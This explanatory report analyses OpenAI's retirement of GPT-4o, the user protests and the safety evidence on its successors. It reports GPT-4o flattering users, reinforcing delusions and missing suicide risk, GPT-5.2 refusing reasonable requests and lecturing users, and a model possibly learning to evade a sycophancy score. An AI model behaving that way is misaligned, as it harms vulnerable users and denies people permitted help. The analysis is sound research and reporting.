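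But GPT-4o's earlier popularity is no better a measure of preference, since many people used it only because it was the default. A fair test would offer the same users both models without favouring either, and OpenAI has not published one.

The figure suggests that little subscription income was at stake. OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month if 100,000 people paying $20 a month for Plus had cancelled, or $16 million if 800,000 had. The loss could have been higher, because some users paid $200 a month for Pro and others used GPT-4o too rarely to appear in a daily count. But many subscribers would probably have stayed for other features.

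### What changed between the two removals

OpenAI reversed the August removal but not the February one, even though Wu found that posts under #keep4o were most frequent around the February retirement. The strength of the protest therefore does not explain the difference. In August, however, many more users outside the dedicated campaign were also complaining. Newton describes a forum full of complaints from people who had lost o3 or whose work GPT-5 had disrupted, as well as from those who missed GPT-4o's warmth.

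| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Successor | GPT-5, released that day with a faulty autoswitcher | GPT-5.2, released in December with settings for tone |
| People affected | Everyone who used the default or had chosen an older model | Mainly the paying users who still chose GPT-4o |
| OpenAI on cost | Turley: "definitely wasn't a cost thing" | No mention of cost; a wish to focus on popular models |
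| Legal exposure | The Raine family sued later that month | That lawsuit and other accusations over deaths |

OpenAI described how the two removals differed in the notice users got, the model that replaced GPT-4o and how much GPT-4o was still used. Its accounts of the two decisions are reasonably consistent. By these accounts, it had acted too suddenly in August, so it kept GPT-4o while it improved the replacement and waited for people to switch. The improvements may not have satisfied the people who stayed with GPT-4o, but there were far fewer of them by February.

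The idea that OpenAI retired GPT-4o to save money is mostly an inference by outsiders. KMJournal argues that cost hastened the model's retirement, because developers paid more per token of input for it than for GPT-5.1 and the same for output. But OpenAI's prices may not match what it spends. A stronger reason to suspect cost is that a provider has to keep computing capacity ready for each model it serves, even when few people use it. Altman acknowledged that capacity mattered for GPT-4.5 on 12 August 2025, when he said that only Pro users could have it because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models.

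The timing of the API shutdown also fits this explanation. In August 2025 OpenAI was still serving GPT-4o to developers, so it could restore the model to ChatGPT without restarting one it had shut down. The following February, it shut down chatgpt-4o-latest in the API four days after removing GPT-4o from the app. Keeping the model in the app would have meant running that version almost entirely for a small group of subscribers. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, and Turley's denial concerned only the first removal.

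Legal risk may have made OpenAI less willing to reverse the second removal, though its influence is harder to assess. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, and other people have blamed the company for deaths, PolitiFact reports. OpenAI therefore had more reason in February than in early August to stop offering a model associated with emotional dependence. But its announcement did not mention the lawsuits, and the company kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for more than five months after the Raine suit, so the litigation did not force an immediate withdrawal.

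### How other retirements compare

OpenAI's later retirements suggest that it normally keeps a model retired, as it did in February, and that its August restoration was an exception. On 11 March 2026 it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, about four months after its release, and moved existing conversations to newer models. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models OpenAI said it had shaped in response to GPT-4o's admirers. Anyone who had settled on it as a substitute lost it 26 days after losing GPT-4o. OpenAI has given developers access until April 2027.

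In May, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it would retire GPT-4.5 and o3. Android Authority described the announcement as quiet and noted that only paying subscribers still had the two models. OpenAI cited "limited usage", as it had with GPT-4o, but published no percentages, so outsiders can't tell whether it applies a consistent threshold. It also didn't explain why it gave GPT-4.5's users less notice than o3's, though GPT-4.5's heavy use of GPUs is one possible reason.

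The retirements of GPT-4.5 and o3 drew much less attention than GPT-4o's, although those models also had few users by the end, all of them paying. GPT-4o, unlike them, had been the default for well over a year, which gave many people time to form habits and attachments before the paywall reduced its audience. Low usage can explain why OpenAI did not reverse any of these retirements, but the number of users at the end is a poor guide to how strongly they will protest.

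Users of other companies' models have protested too. On 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people held a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of models made by Anthropic. Newton reports that Anthropic had announced in May that it would retire three of these models, and ended access two months later. The funeral included a mock ritual to bring Claude 3 back, but people also spoke about how much the models had influenced their lives.

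A post on Google's developer forum, *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, applied Keep4o's arguments to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its writer asked Google to keep the model online and accused the company of a "bait-and-switch", arguing that people had built their work and trust around it. A reply sympathised about notice and migration time and pointed to Google's feedback form, but made no concession. A single post is also little evidence of how many people agreed.

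The protest over GPT-4o is weak evidence on its own that the model was unsafe, because people also mourn models with different training and different makers. VentureBeat reported a critic's argument that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the passionate campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. The model's sycophancy may well have strengthened some people's attachment.

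OpenAI has continued to replace its models quickly. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, Digital Matters reports, and in November it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of the model called the news "painful" and considered GPT-5.6 better than its successor, GPT-6.2, which OpenAI was already rolling out.

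## Whether the replacement models are safer

People who defend moving GPT-4o's users to a newer model often argue that the newer model is safer, whatever those users prefer. OpenAI did not give this reason when it retired GPT-4o, but some of its published results support it. In the company's tests, GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did, and clinicians found fewer bad responses among GPT-5's replies to people in distress. However, these results measure only what the models write. A model can also get better at recognising suicidal users while refusing more harmless questions.

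### Sycophancy in GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI tried to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing its system instructions, which has a more limited effect than further training. For GPT-5, it changed the training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, then used the scores as a reward signal that penalised flattery. The reward signal that OpenAI added in April had instead favoured replies that users liked.

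OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with the most recent version of GPT-4o in an offline test, where each model answered a fixed set of messages that might draw out sycophancy. Lower scores were better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 (64% lower) and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% among paying users.

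These tests used the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, while outside researchers often have to test older snapshots through the API. But OpenAI trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score and did not say whether the tests used a different scoring method. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the training score detects. The results also apply to GPT-5 as it was at launch. OpenAI made it warmer about a week later, and if warmth tends to increase sycophancy, the updated version may have flattered users more.

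Sycophancy had not disappeared from OpenAI's models by 2026. Naveed and Fain found it in GPT-5.4-mini, but they did not test GPT-4o, so their result does not show whether the problem had shrunk.

GPT-5's other results were mixed compared with GPT-4o's. OpenAI found that GPT-5's factual claims contained errors 26% less often, and that the two models were about equally resistant to users trying to trick them into breaking the rules. GPT-5 did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on content involving sexual exploitation, although staff who reviewed the sexual content judged the violations low in severity.

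### How many users show signs of crisis or attachment

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how often people showed signs of serious distress or unusual attachment in ChatGPT conversations.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
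| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that they could change materially as its methods improved.

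Rare conditions are hard to count because even an accurate detector flags many people by mistake. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million (0.15%) really show a sign, and that a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, giving an estimate of 0.23% instead of 0.15%. These error rates are hypothetical. OpenAI did not publish its own, but it acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

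The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some of the people counted would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and some may have turned to it for help. A breakdown by model might have shown whether heightened attachment was more common among GPT-4o users, but OpenAI didn't provide one.

### Replies to people in distress

The most direct comparison of how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to users in distress comes from the same October publication. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed over 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and judged which were undesirable.

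| Subject | Replies reviewed | Fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

These are large improvements, and the judgements were made by people with clinical training, who agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI called that level of agreement fair. But the company published only relative reductions. A 52% reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 24, or from 4 to about 2. The larger fall would be a much stronger reason to move people off the old model.

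The choice of conversations may also have favoured GPT-5. OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. If it found them by looking for earlier models' failures, GPT-4o would do worse on them than on equally difficult conversations chosen without regard to any model's record. OpenAI did not publish enough about the selection to show whether this happened.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved greatly on two new tests between the versions of 15 August and 3 October. In the mental-health test, users show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. In the emotional-reliance test, they show signs of unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. Another language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules. The pass rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental-health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional-reliance test.

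So the GPT-5 that most users had in the weeks after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o did badly on these tests. The tests were built from cases that existing models handled poorly, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary conversations. GPT-4o may have done even worse. OpenAI has said GPT-5 reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. But the safety argument for retiring GPT-4o was much stronger in February 2026 than in August 2025, because much of the measured improvement came after the first removal.

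OpenAI also reported that bad replies in real conversations had fallen since August by about 65% for mental health, 65% for self-harm and 80% for emotional reliance. For self-harm, it credited additional safeguards as well as the improved model. By then ChatGPT could send a sensitive conversation to a safer model even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Some GPT-4o users in crisis were therefore already getting replies from a newer model, so retiring GPT-4o would improve safety less than it otherwise would have.

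### The models that followed

Users who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has replaced its default model several times since. Its "Instant" versions usually answer without long reasoning. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026).

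| Model | Mental health, fixed test | Emotional reliance, fixed test | Mental health, simulated users | Emotional reliance, simulated users | Self-harm, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% | | | |
| GPT-5, October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% | | | |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% | 83.2% | 94.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 93.8% | 100% | 95.2% | 92.0% |
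| GPT-5.3 Instant | | | 98.5% | 99.2% | 91.1% |

In the fixed tests, the model writes the last reply in a prepared conversation, and the score is the share of replies that keep to the rules. OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant's launch in March 2026. Another program plays a difficult user and responds to what the model writes, and all of the model's replies count towards the score. This is closer to a real conversation, in which an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

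Small differences in the table may mean little. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on a test of emotional reliance in October and 68.8% on a test with the same name in November. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change.

OpenAI's model handled emotional reliance slightly worse after the company made it more conversational. The share of replies that broke the rules rose from 1.4% for the October version of GPT-5 to 5.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant. Early measurements of real conversations also showed an increase, but with low statistical confidence. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that feedback from people who preferred that model's style had shaped GPT-5.1, so the increase may be a side effect of giving them what they asked for. GPT-5.3 Instant later scored 99.2% in tests with simulated users, which suggests that OpenAI could reduce this effect.

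Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reported the company's claim that GPT-5.2 scored higher for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. For emotional reliance, the reasoning version's score rose from 78.5% to 95.5%, but the Instant version's fell from 94.5% to 93.8%.

None of these three cards gives GPT-4o's scores for mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI mostly compares each model with its recent predecessors, and it continued to do so in later releases. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement on the mental-health measures when that model came out in 2026, and objected that they checked only for policy violations. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk situations. Together, these comparisons can't establish how much safer the latest model is than GPT-4o, because the tests have changed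 and some scores have fallen between releases.

The chief weakness of these scores is that a reply passes if it breaks no rules. A chatbot that answered every sad message with only a helpline number might pass nearly every case and still be useless to most people who wrote to it.

### Whether the newer models lost their empathy

Many of GPT-4o's supporters complained that its successors had lost its empathy. In the preprint *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026), Keeman and Keeman tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, an older reasoning model. They ran o4-mini by mistake but kept the results.

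A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts, each with ten user messages that stayed the same whatever the model replied. Eight scripts dealt with mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six with companionship, including a romantic attachment to the chatbot and a teenager looking for an AI friend. In each script the user confides a problem, presses for advice, grows more attached and then raises a new difficulty before the conversation resolves.

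Each model received a short instruction to be supportive, warm and honest about its limitations, and was told it was not a therapist. Every script ran five times with each model, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, considering the conversation so far.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
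| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundaries between user and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the models overall. They did differ in the mental-health scripts, where the newer models scored slightly higher, the opposite of what users had claimed (p = 0.023, meaning a 2.3% chance of seeing differences at least this large if the models were really alike). GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but worse at staying out of matters that the scoring rules reserved for professionals. The weighted total, in which crisis detection counted for 30% and advice safety for 20%, did not differ significantly.

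The overall averages hide low scores at some points in the conversations. In the script about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and Keeman and Keeman report that it failed to recognise the danger in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In the script about a lonely retired person who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4.0 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's was still 9.87. GPT-4o did better on advice safety in the script about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

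The study is useful evidence that GPT-4o could miss a crisis, but it did not compare the models that ChatGPT users moved between. It tested the August 2024 API snapshot of GPT-4o, without the 2025 updates to the model's style or the app's memory. GPT-5-mini was not GPT-4o's replacement. The GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, and the small reasoning model, which developers can call through the API, as the successor to o4-mini. Subscribers who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 moved to GPT-5.2, which the study did not test either.

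All three models had a median of 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room for a better model to stand out, and the instruction to be warm may have made them more alike. No clinician scored the replies for comparison. Michael Keeman founded the company that develops the scoring software, which nobody had independently validated. Running a script five times shows how much a model's replies vary but adds no new situations, so the results depend heavily on the 14 scripts. None of the six measures covered sycophancy, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4o was more inclined to tell these users what they wanted to hear.

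Keeman and Keeman suggest that people loved GPT-4o because it was erratic. They think users remembered its occasional striking insights and didn't notice when it missed something. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and it had no comparable following. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. Their explanation is conjecture, since no users took part in the study.

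The preprint also gives a misleading date, February 2026, for the end of API access to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that month's retirement, it wrote, "In the API, there are no changes at this time." OpenAI did shut down chatgpt-4o-latest that month, but the snapshot that Keeman and Keeman tested stayed available.

### Needless refusals and a patronising tone

Users who objected to the successors often described a different kind of harm. They complained that the newer models refused reasonable requests, lectured them or treated ordinary sadness as an emergency. OpenAI has conceded that GPT-5.2, the model it moved people to, still had much of this problem. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to address "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

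OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, 18 days after the retirement, to fix problems with GPT-5.2 Instant. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company wrote that the older model had sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and that its tone was sometimes "cringe" because it could be overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' feelings. When asked to help calculate an arrow's path for long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of what it would not do. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by assuring them that they were "not broken", though nothing in the question suggested they thought so.

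Digital Today relayed a TechRadar comparison in which a user mentioned losing a reusable shopping bag again. GPT-5.2 offered needless consolation, while the newer GPT-5.3 Instant went more directly to a solution, though some of its replies were still overemotional.

Making a model less cautious can also weaken its safety. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both the fixed and the simulated tests, though it saw no rise in bad replies about self-harm in its trials with real users. The newer model also did worse on sexual content and on some decisions about medical emergencies, especially when to ask for more information before referring someone to a doctor. OpenAI does not attribute these declines to fewer refusals, and one update can change many things.

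OpenAI intends some of the replies that users experience as rejection. In one of its published examples, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to human relationships rather than replace them, and asks what makes these conversations easier. A user who spends too much time with the chatbot might benefit from this reply. Someone who is housebound, or who finds most conversation exhausting, may take it as disapproval from their main source of company. OpenAI's tests count the reply as good in both cases.

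OpenAI has admitted that needless refusals and presumptuous replies occurred, but its admissions don't establish how common they were or whether they did lasting harm. Such replies could matter in a crisis, because a person who expects a lecture may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to the chatbot or switch to a less careful one. A test of single conversations would miss this because it scores only the chatbot's replies to people who still confide in it.

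In Keeman and Keeman's experiments, GPT-4o was the most reliable at sending people to a doctor, and GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice. So the complaints also don't show that every successor was more cautious than GPT-4o. Users may have objected more to how GPT-5.2 expressed caution than to the caution itself.

### The lawsuits

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of contributing to deaths or mental-health crises through ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents filed the best-known one in August 2025, the month GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the conversations at issue were probably with GPT-4o or an earlier model. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbot interfaces, the family's filings also allege that the GPT-5 system card reveals a badly inadequate system of testing for behaviour that could lead to such deaths.

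Digital Watch reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in a wrongful-death suit over an American teenager and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. OpenAI also promised to improve how the chatbot responds to warning signs. Even if ChatGPT did suggest help, it could also have contributed to the death during a long exchange.

On 27 February 2026, two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement from the app, OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court had combined a number of these cases into one proceeding in California. The company did not say how many, but noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The court had not yet assigned a judge. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement, arguing that initial filings often leave out relevant facts. Coordinating lawsuits lets one judge manage them together and does not decide whether any of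 the allegations is true.

Even if the plaintiffs prove that GPT-4o contributed to these deaths, the verdicts would not show how much safer its successors are. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for over a year, so it would probably have featured in more lawsuits than an equally dangerous model that lasted a few months. A fair comparison would need the number of serious incidents for each model and the hours that vulnerable people spent talking to it. The suits can still produce evidence that laboratory tests do not, such as complete records of months-long conversations.

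Long conversations remain difficult for the newer models too. In October 2025, OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in a set of long, hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. It has since described recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge". OpenAI is trying to connect signs spread across many messages that may each look harmless alone.

### What happened to the people who moved

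None of these tests followed people as they moved from GPT-4o to its successor. Keeman and Keeman used scripted users, and OpenAI's clinicians judged replies without meeting the people who might receive them. OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5 involved real users of both models, but the published results covered how sycophantic the replies were, not whether the people who received GPT-5 slept better, saw more of their friends or made wiser decisions.

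The #Keep4o Community's survey mainly reached people who wanted GPT-4o back, so it does not fill this gap. Someone who developed a delusion through using the model and recovered after losing access to it would have been unlikely to answer.

OpenAI could have learned more from the retirement. It could have asked subscribers who regularly used GPT-4o to join a study, then randomly assigned half of them to keep the model for another six months. Researchers could have measured loneliness, distress and time spent with other people in both groups, before the other half lost the model and at intervals afterwards. Measurements taken after two weeks would mostly reflect grief at the loss, so only later ones could show whether people had found other support, become less dependent or moved to another chatbot that agreed with them.

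## Alternatives to abrupt removal

Instead of simply removing a model for everyone, a provider can give longer notice, send only risky messages to another model, make the successor warmer, keep the old model for some people, help users move what they have built up with the old model, or store it without serving it. OpenAI tried several of these measures with GPT-4o, and Anthropic tried others with its Claude models. Neither company has published a trial comparing these measures, so the evidence comes mostly from users' reactions and from what each measure can technically do.

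### Notice and a period of overlap

During a notice period, users can test the successor on their own work while they can still switch back to the old model, and save whatever they want to keep. Software developers are used to this arrangement. Wu cites research on APIs recommending that companies mark a feature as deprecated, and tell developers what to use instead, before removing it.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Actual notice has ranged from 60 days for Claude Haiku 3 to 189 days for Claude Opus 3. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually about a year after release, so customers can see roughly how long a model will last when they start using it.

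Anthropic also closes a model to new API customers once it announces the model's retirement. The same rule in a chatbot app would stop new users from becoming attached to a model that was about to be retired. OpenAI set no such rule when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, so anyone who bought a subscription over the next six months could start using the model.

During a long overlap, people keep using a model the provider may consider less safe. If GPT-4o was more likely than its successor to miss signs that a user was suicidal, each extra month of access carried some risk. Sudden removal is also risky because it can distress people who relied on the model. No study has measured both risks in the same users, so there is no good basis for saying that 90 days is safer than 15.

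Advance notice addresses the complaint about suddenness, but many protesters had other complaints. Wu found that 48% of the posts asking for fair notice, transition or replacement also said nothing equivalent could replace GPT-4o. Part of this overlap exists because Wu coded objections to an inadequate substitute as demands for a fair transition. Even so, a later retirement date alone would not have satisfied people who thought the successor was worse.

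Some indirect evidence suggests that preparation helps. Soulmate users who knew their app was closing often planned for it with their companions, and people who imagined an unwelcome update expected to mourn less if they could go back to the old version. Neither result shows how much notice is enough.

### European law on changes to a digital service

Consumers in the European Union have a legal right to some notice. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers digital services that a company supplies over a period of time. Article 19 lets the company change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, but only under these conditions:

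- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra for the change.
- The company informs the consumer clearly and comprehensibly.
- If the change would harm the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company explains it "reasonably in advance" in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. It must include the timing and the consumer's right to end the contract or keep the unmodified service.

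A consumer who suffers more than minor harm from a change can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving notice or of the change itself, whichever is later. For a subscriber whom OpenAI notified on 29 January 2026 of the 13 February retirement, this period would have run until 15 March.

The right to end the contract does not apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still conforms to the contract. Leaving GPT-4o in the model picker for existing subscribers would probably have met this condition. The frozen version of GPT-4o that campaigners proposed in May 2026 would not have met it, because subscribers would have paid a separate fee.

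Article 19 does not mention AI models, so a court would first have to decide whether removing one model from ChatGPT modifies the service. OpenAI could argue that subscribers pay for ChatGPT, which still answers their questions, perhaps better than before. A subscriber could reply that the menu offered GPT-4o by name and that they paid mainly to use it. The court would also have to decide whether the harm was more than minor. Someone who had built a year of work around GPT-4o could show this more easily than someone who had tried it twice.

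If the article does apply, the August 2025 removal would be hard to defend, since OpenAI gave no advance notice. It is less clear whether the 15 days' notice in 2026 would be enough, because the article sets no minimum number of days. The European Union intended its rules on such changes to be "fully harmonised", which generally prevents member countries from requiring longer notice.

Even a successful claim would give Keep4o supporters little of what they wanted, because the article lets consumers leave when a company changes the service but doesn't oblige the company to keep the old version. Monthly subscribers can leave soon anyway. The law gives providers some reason to announce changes early and keep old versions available, but it doesn't distinguish changes that make a chatbot safer from those that make it cheaper to run.

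### Routing sensitive messages to another model

Routing keeps the old model available and uses a different one only for messages that seem to need more care. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model according to the conversation. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) set out a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate into breaking them.

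By the end of the month, OpenAI was describing a wider range of conversations in which ChatGPT might switch models. Willison (2025) reproduced an explanation by Nick Turley, who acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses" and said the company had begun testing switches when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. Turley compared this to the existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model.

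The change from "acute distress" to "emotional topics" mattered a great deal to people who used GPT-4o as a companion. Few ChatGPT users are in acute distress in a given week, but someone who confides in a chatbot every evening writes about emotional topics most of the time. If the router worked as Turley described, these users could lose GPT-4o in the conversations they had chosen it for.

The replacement was also hard to notice. GPT-5 received the earlier conversation, so it could refer to what GPT-4o had just written, and GPT-4o then continued from GPT-5's reply. A user might notice only that one answer sounded different.

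Users called routing a covert replacement. A petition asked OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o, 量子位 reports. According to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a news report on the launch, critics also accused the company of treating adults like children. The charge of secrecy is partly fair. OpenAI had published its plan more than three weeks earlier, but users had to ask which model had written a particular reply.

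OpenAI could have answered this complaint by labelling each routed reply with the name of the model that wrote it. This would have disclosed each switch, though the system would still have overridden the user's choice. Labels could have a drawback, because someone who has just confided something painful would see that the app had singled out their message. OpenAI could reduce this problem by labelling every reply, routed or not, so that the presence of a label did not signal concern.

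Google plans a similar substitution for developers. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026, Google will automatically send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. Programs that use the old names will keep working, but their answers, speed and costs will change. Google has at least announced the date, so developers who follow its notices can test the new models before the switch.

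Routing is aimed more directly at emergencies than the other measures that keep the old model in use. It works less well against harm that builds up slowly, because a user who becomes a little more dependent each week, or whose chatbot keeps praising a bad business plan, may never send a message that shows acute distress. Routing also doesn't help when the router fails to detect a crisis.

It is unclear how much routing alone contributed to the improvements OpenAI reported in October 2025, because the update also included a retrained default model, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. To measure routing's effect, OpenAI would have to compare the replies users received to routed messages with the replies GPT-4o would have given. It could do this without sending the riskier replies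 to anyone.

Routing also prompted new protests while GPT-4o was still available. Wu classified 4,540 posts as mainly about routing and other interference with the model, and 3,861 as mainly about how OpenAI managed its removal and replacement. Among the posts that demanded an end to such interference, 39% said that GPT-4o had no equivalent, 30% praised its style, and 15% appealed to users' rights. These users seem to have objected more often to the quality of the substitute's replies than to being overruled. A better substitute might therefore have reduced the anger more than a label.

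### Successors with adjustable warmth

OpenAI's main offer to people who missed GPT-4o's manner was to let them adjust its successor's. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI pointed to base styles such as "Friendly" and to controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The app's personalisation menu also let users choose how many emoji they wanted.

OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the controls work, but OpenAI called its January change to GPT-5.2's default personality a "System Prompt Update", meaning that it changed the model's system instructions. If the user's settings work the same way, choosing "Friendly" adds a description of the desired style without changing the model's parameters. GPT-4o's manner came largely from training, so an instruction to be warm would only approximate it.

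The settings also don't prevent the model from changing. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 on 10 February, three days before it removed GPT-4o, so a user who had spent January tuning GPT-5.2 to resemble GPT-4o could have found that it sounded different at the same settings.

The safety concern is that these controls may restore GPT-4o's sycophancy along with its warmth. The experiments on warmth suggest that separating the two is possible but difficult, especially if the model is warm regardless of the subject.

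OpenAI could test its controls by giving the model the same prompts at the lowest and highest warmth settings. The prompts might include weak business plans, false medical beliefs and family quarrels in which the user was at fault. If, to use invented figures, the model wrongly agreed with the user in 10% of cases at the lowest setting and 25% at the highest, the extra warmth would have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. OpenAI could then limit the control to the range in which the rate stayed low. The retirement announcement gave no measurements of this kind.

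A style control can satisfy only users who mainly wanted the old model's style. Wu found 7,002 posts that gave GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies as a reason to keep it, but only 749 of them (11%) gave no other reason, and 2,944 (42%) also mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship. The new model may use the same friendly words without seeming like the companion a user had known for a year.

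These posts came from people who were still protesting, so they are weak evidence about users who tried the controls and were content. The share of GPT-4o's regular users who settled on an adjusted GPT-5.2 would be the most useful evidence, but only OpenAI could calculate it.

### Continued access for some users

A provider can also keep the old model for a smaller group. From August 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-4o in ChatGPT to paying customers. This exposed fewer people to the model's faults, but being able to pay for a sycophantic model does not mean someone can use it safely. Paying customers may even be more at risk, since people who depend on a chatbot have a strong reason to pay for it.

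An age limit would exclude minors, who clearly need more protection. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for people over 18, based on "treating adults like adults". It had already introduced a system in most markets to predict which users are under 18. OpenAI did not offer GPT-4o as part of the adult version. If it had, the age limit would have kept out many teenagers but would not have protected adults with delusions or a growing dependence. Age prediction will also sometimes be wrong.

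Limits on use would address risk more directly. The frozen version that campaigners proposed in May 2026 included a daily cap, which would at least prevent people from talking to it for hours. No study has established that long use causes dependence, so a cap might reduce dependence or only interrupt it.

Cost becomes a bigger obstacle to keeping an old model available as its users leave. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that the cost and complexity of serving models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. Suppose that keeping one old model available costs $200,000 a month, however few people use it. Split among 100,000 users, that is $2 each, but among 1,000 it is $200. The actual costs are not public, but if they behave this way, an extra fee could work for a large group of loyal users and fail once most of them had left.

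Organisations have better ways to keep a model than individuals do. Wu notes that organisations can often protect themselves through contracts and technical resources, while individuals and small firms usually can't. For example, OpenAI has offered some developers dedicated computing capacity.

### The API as a refuge

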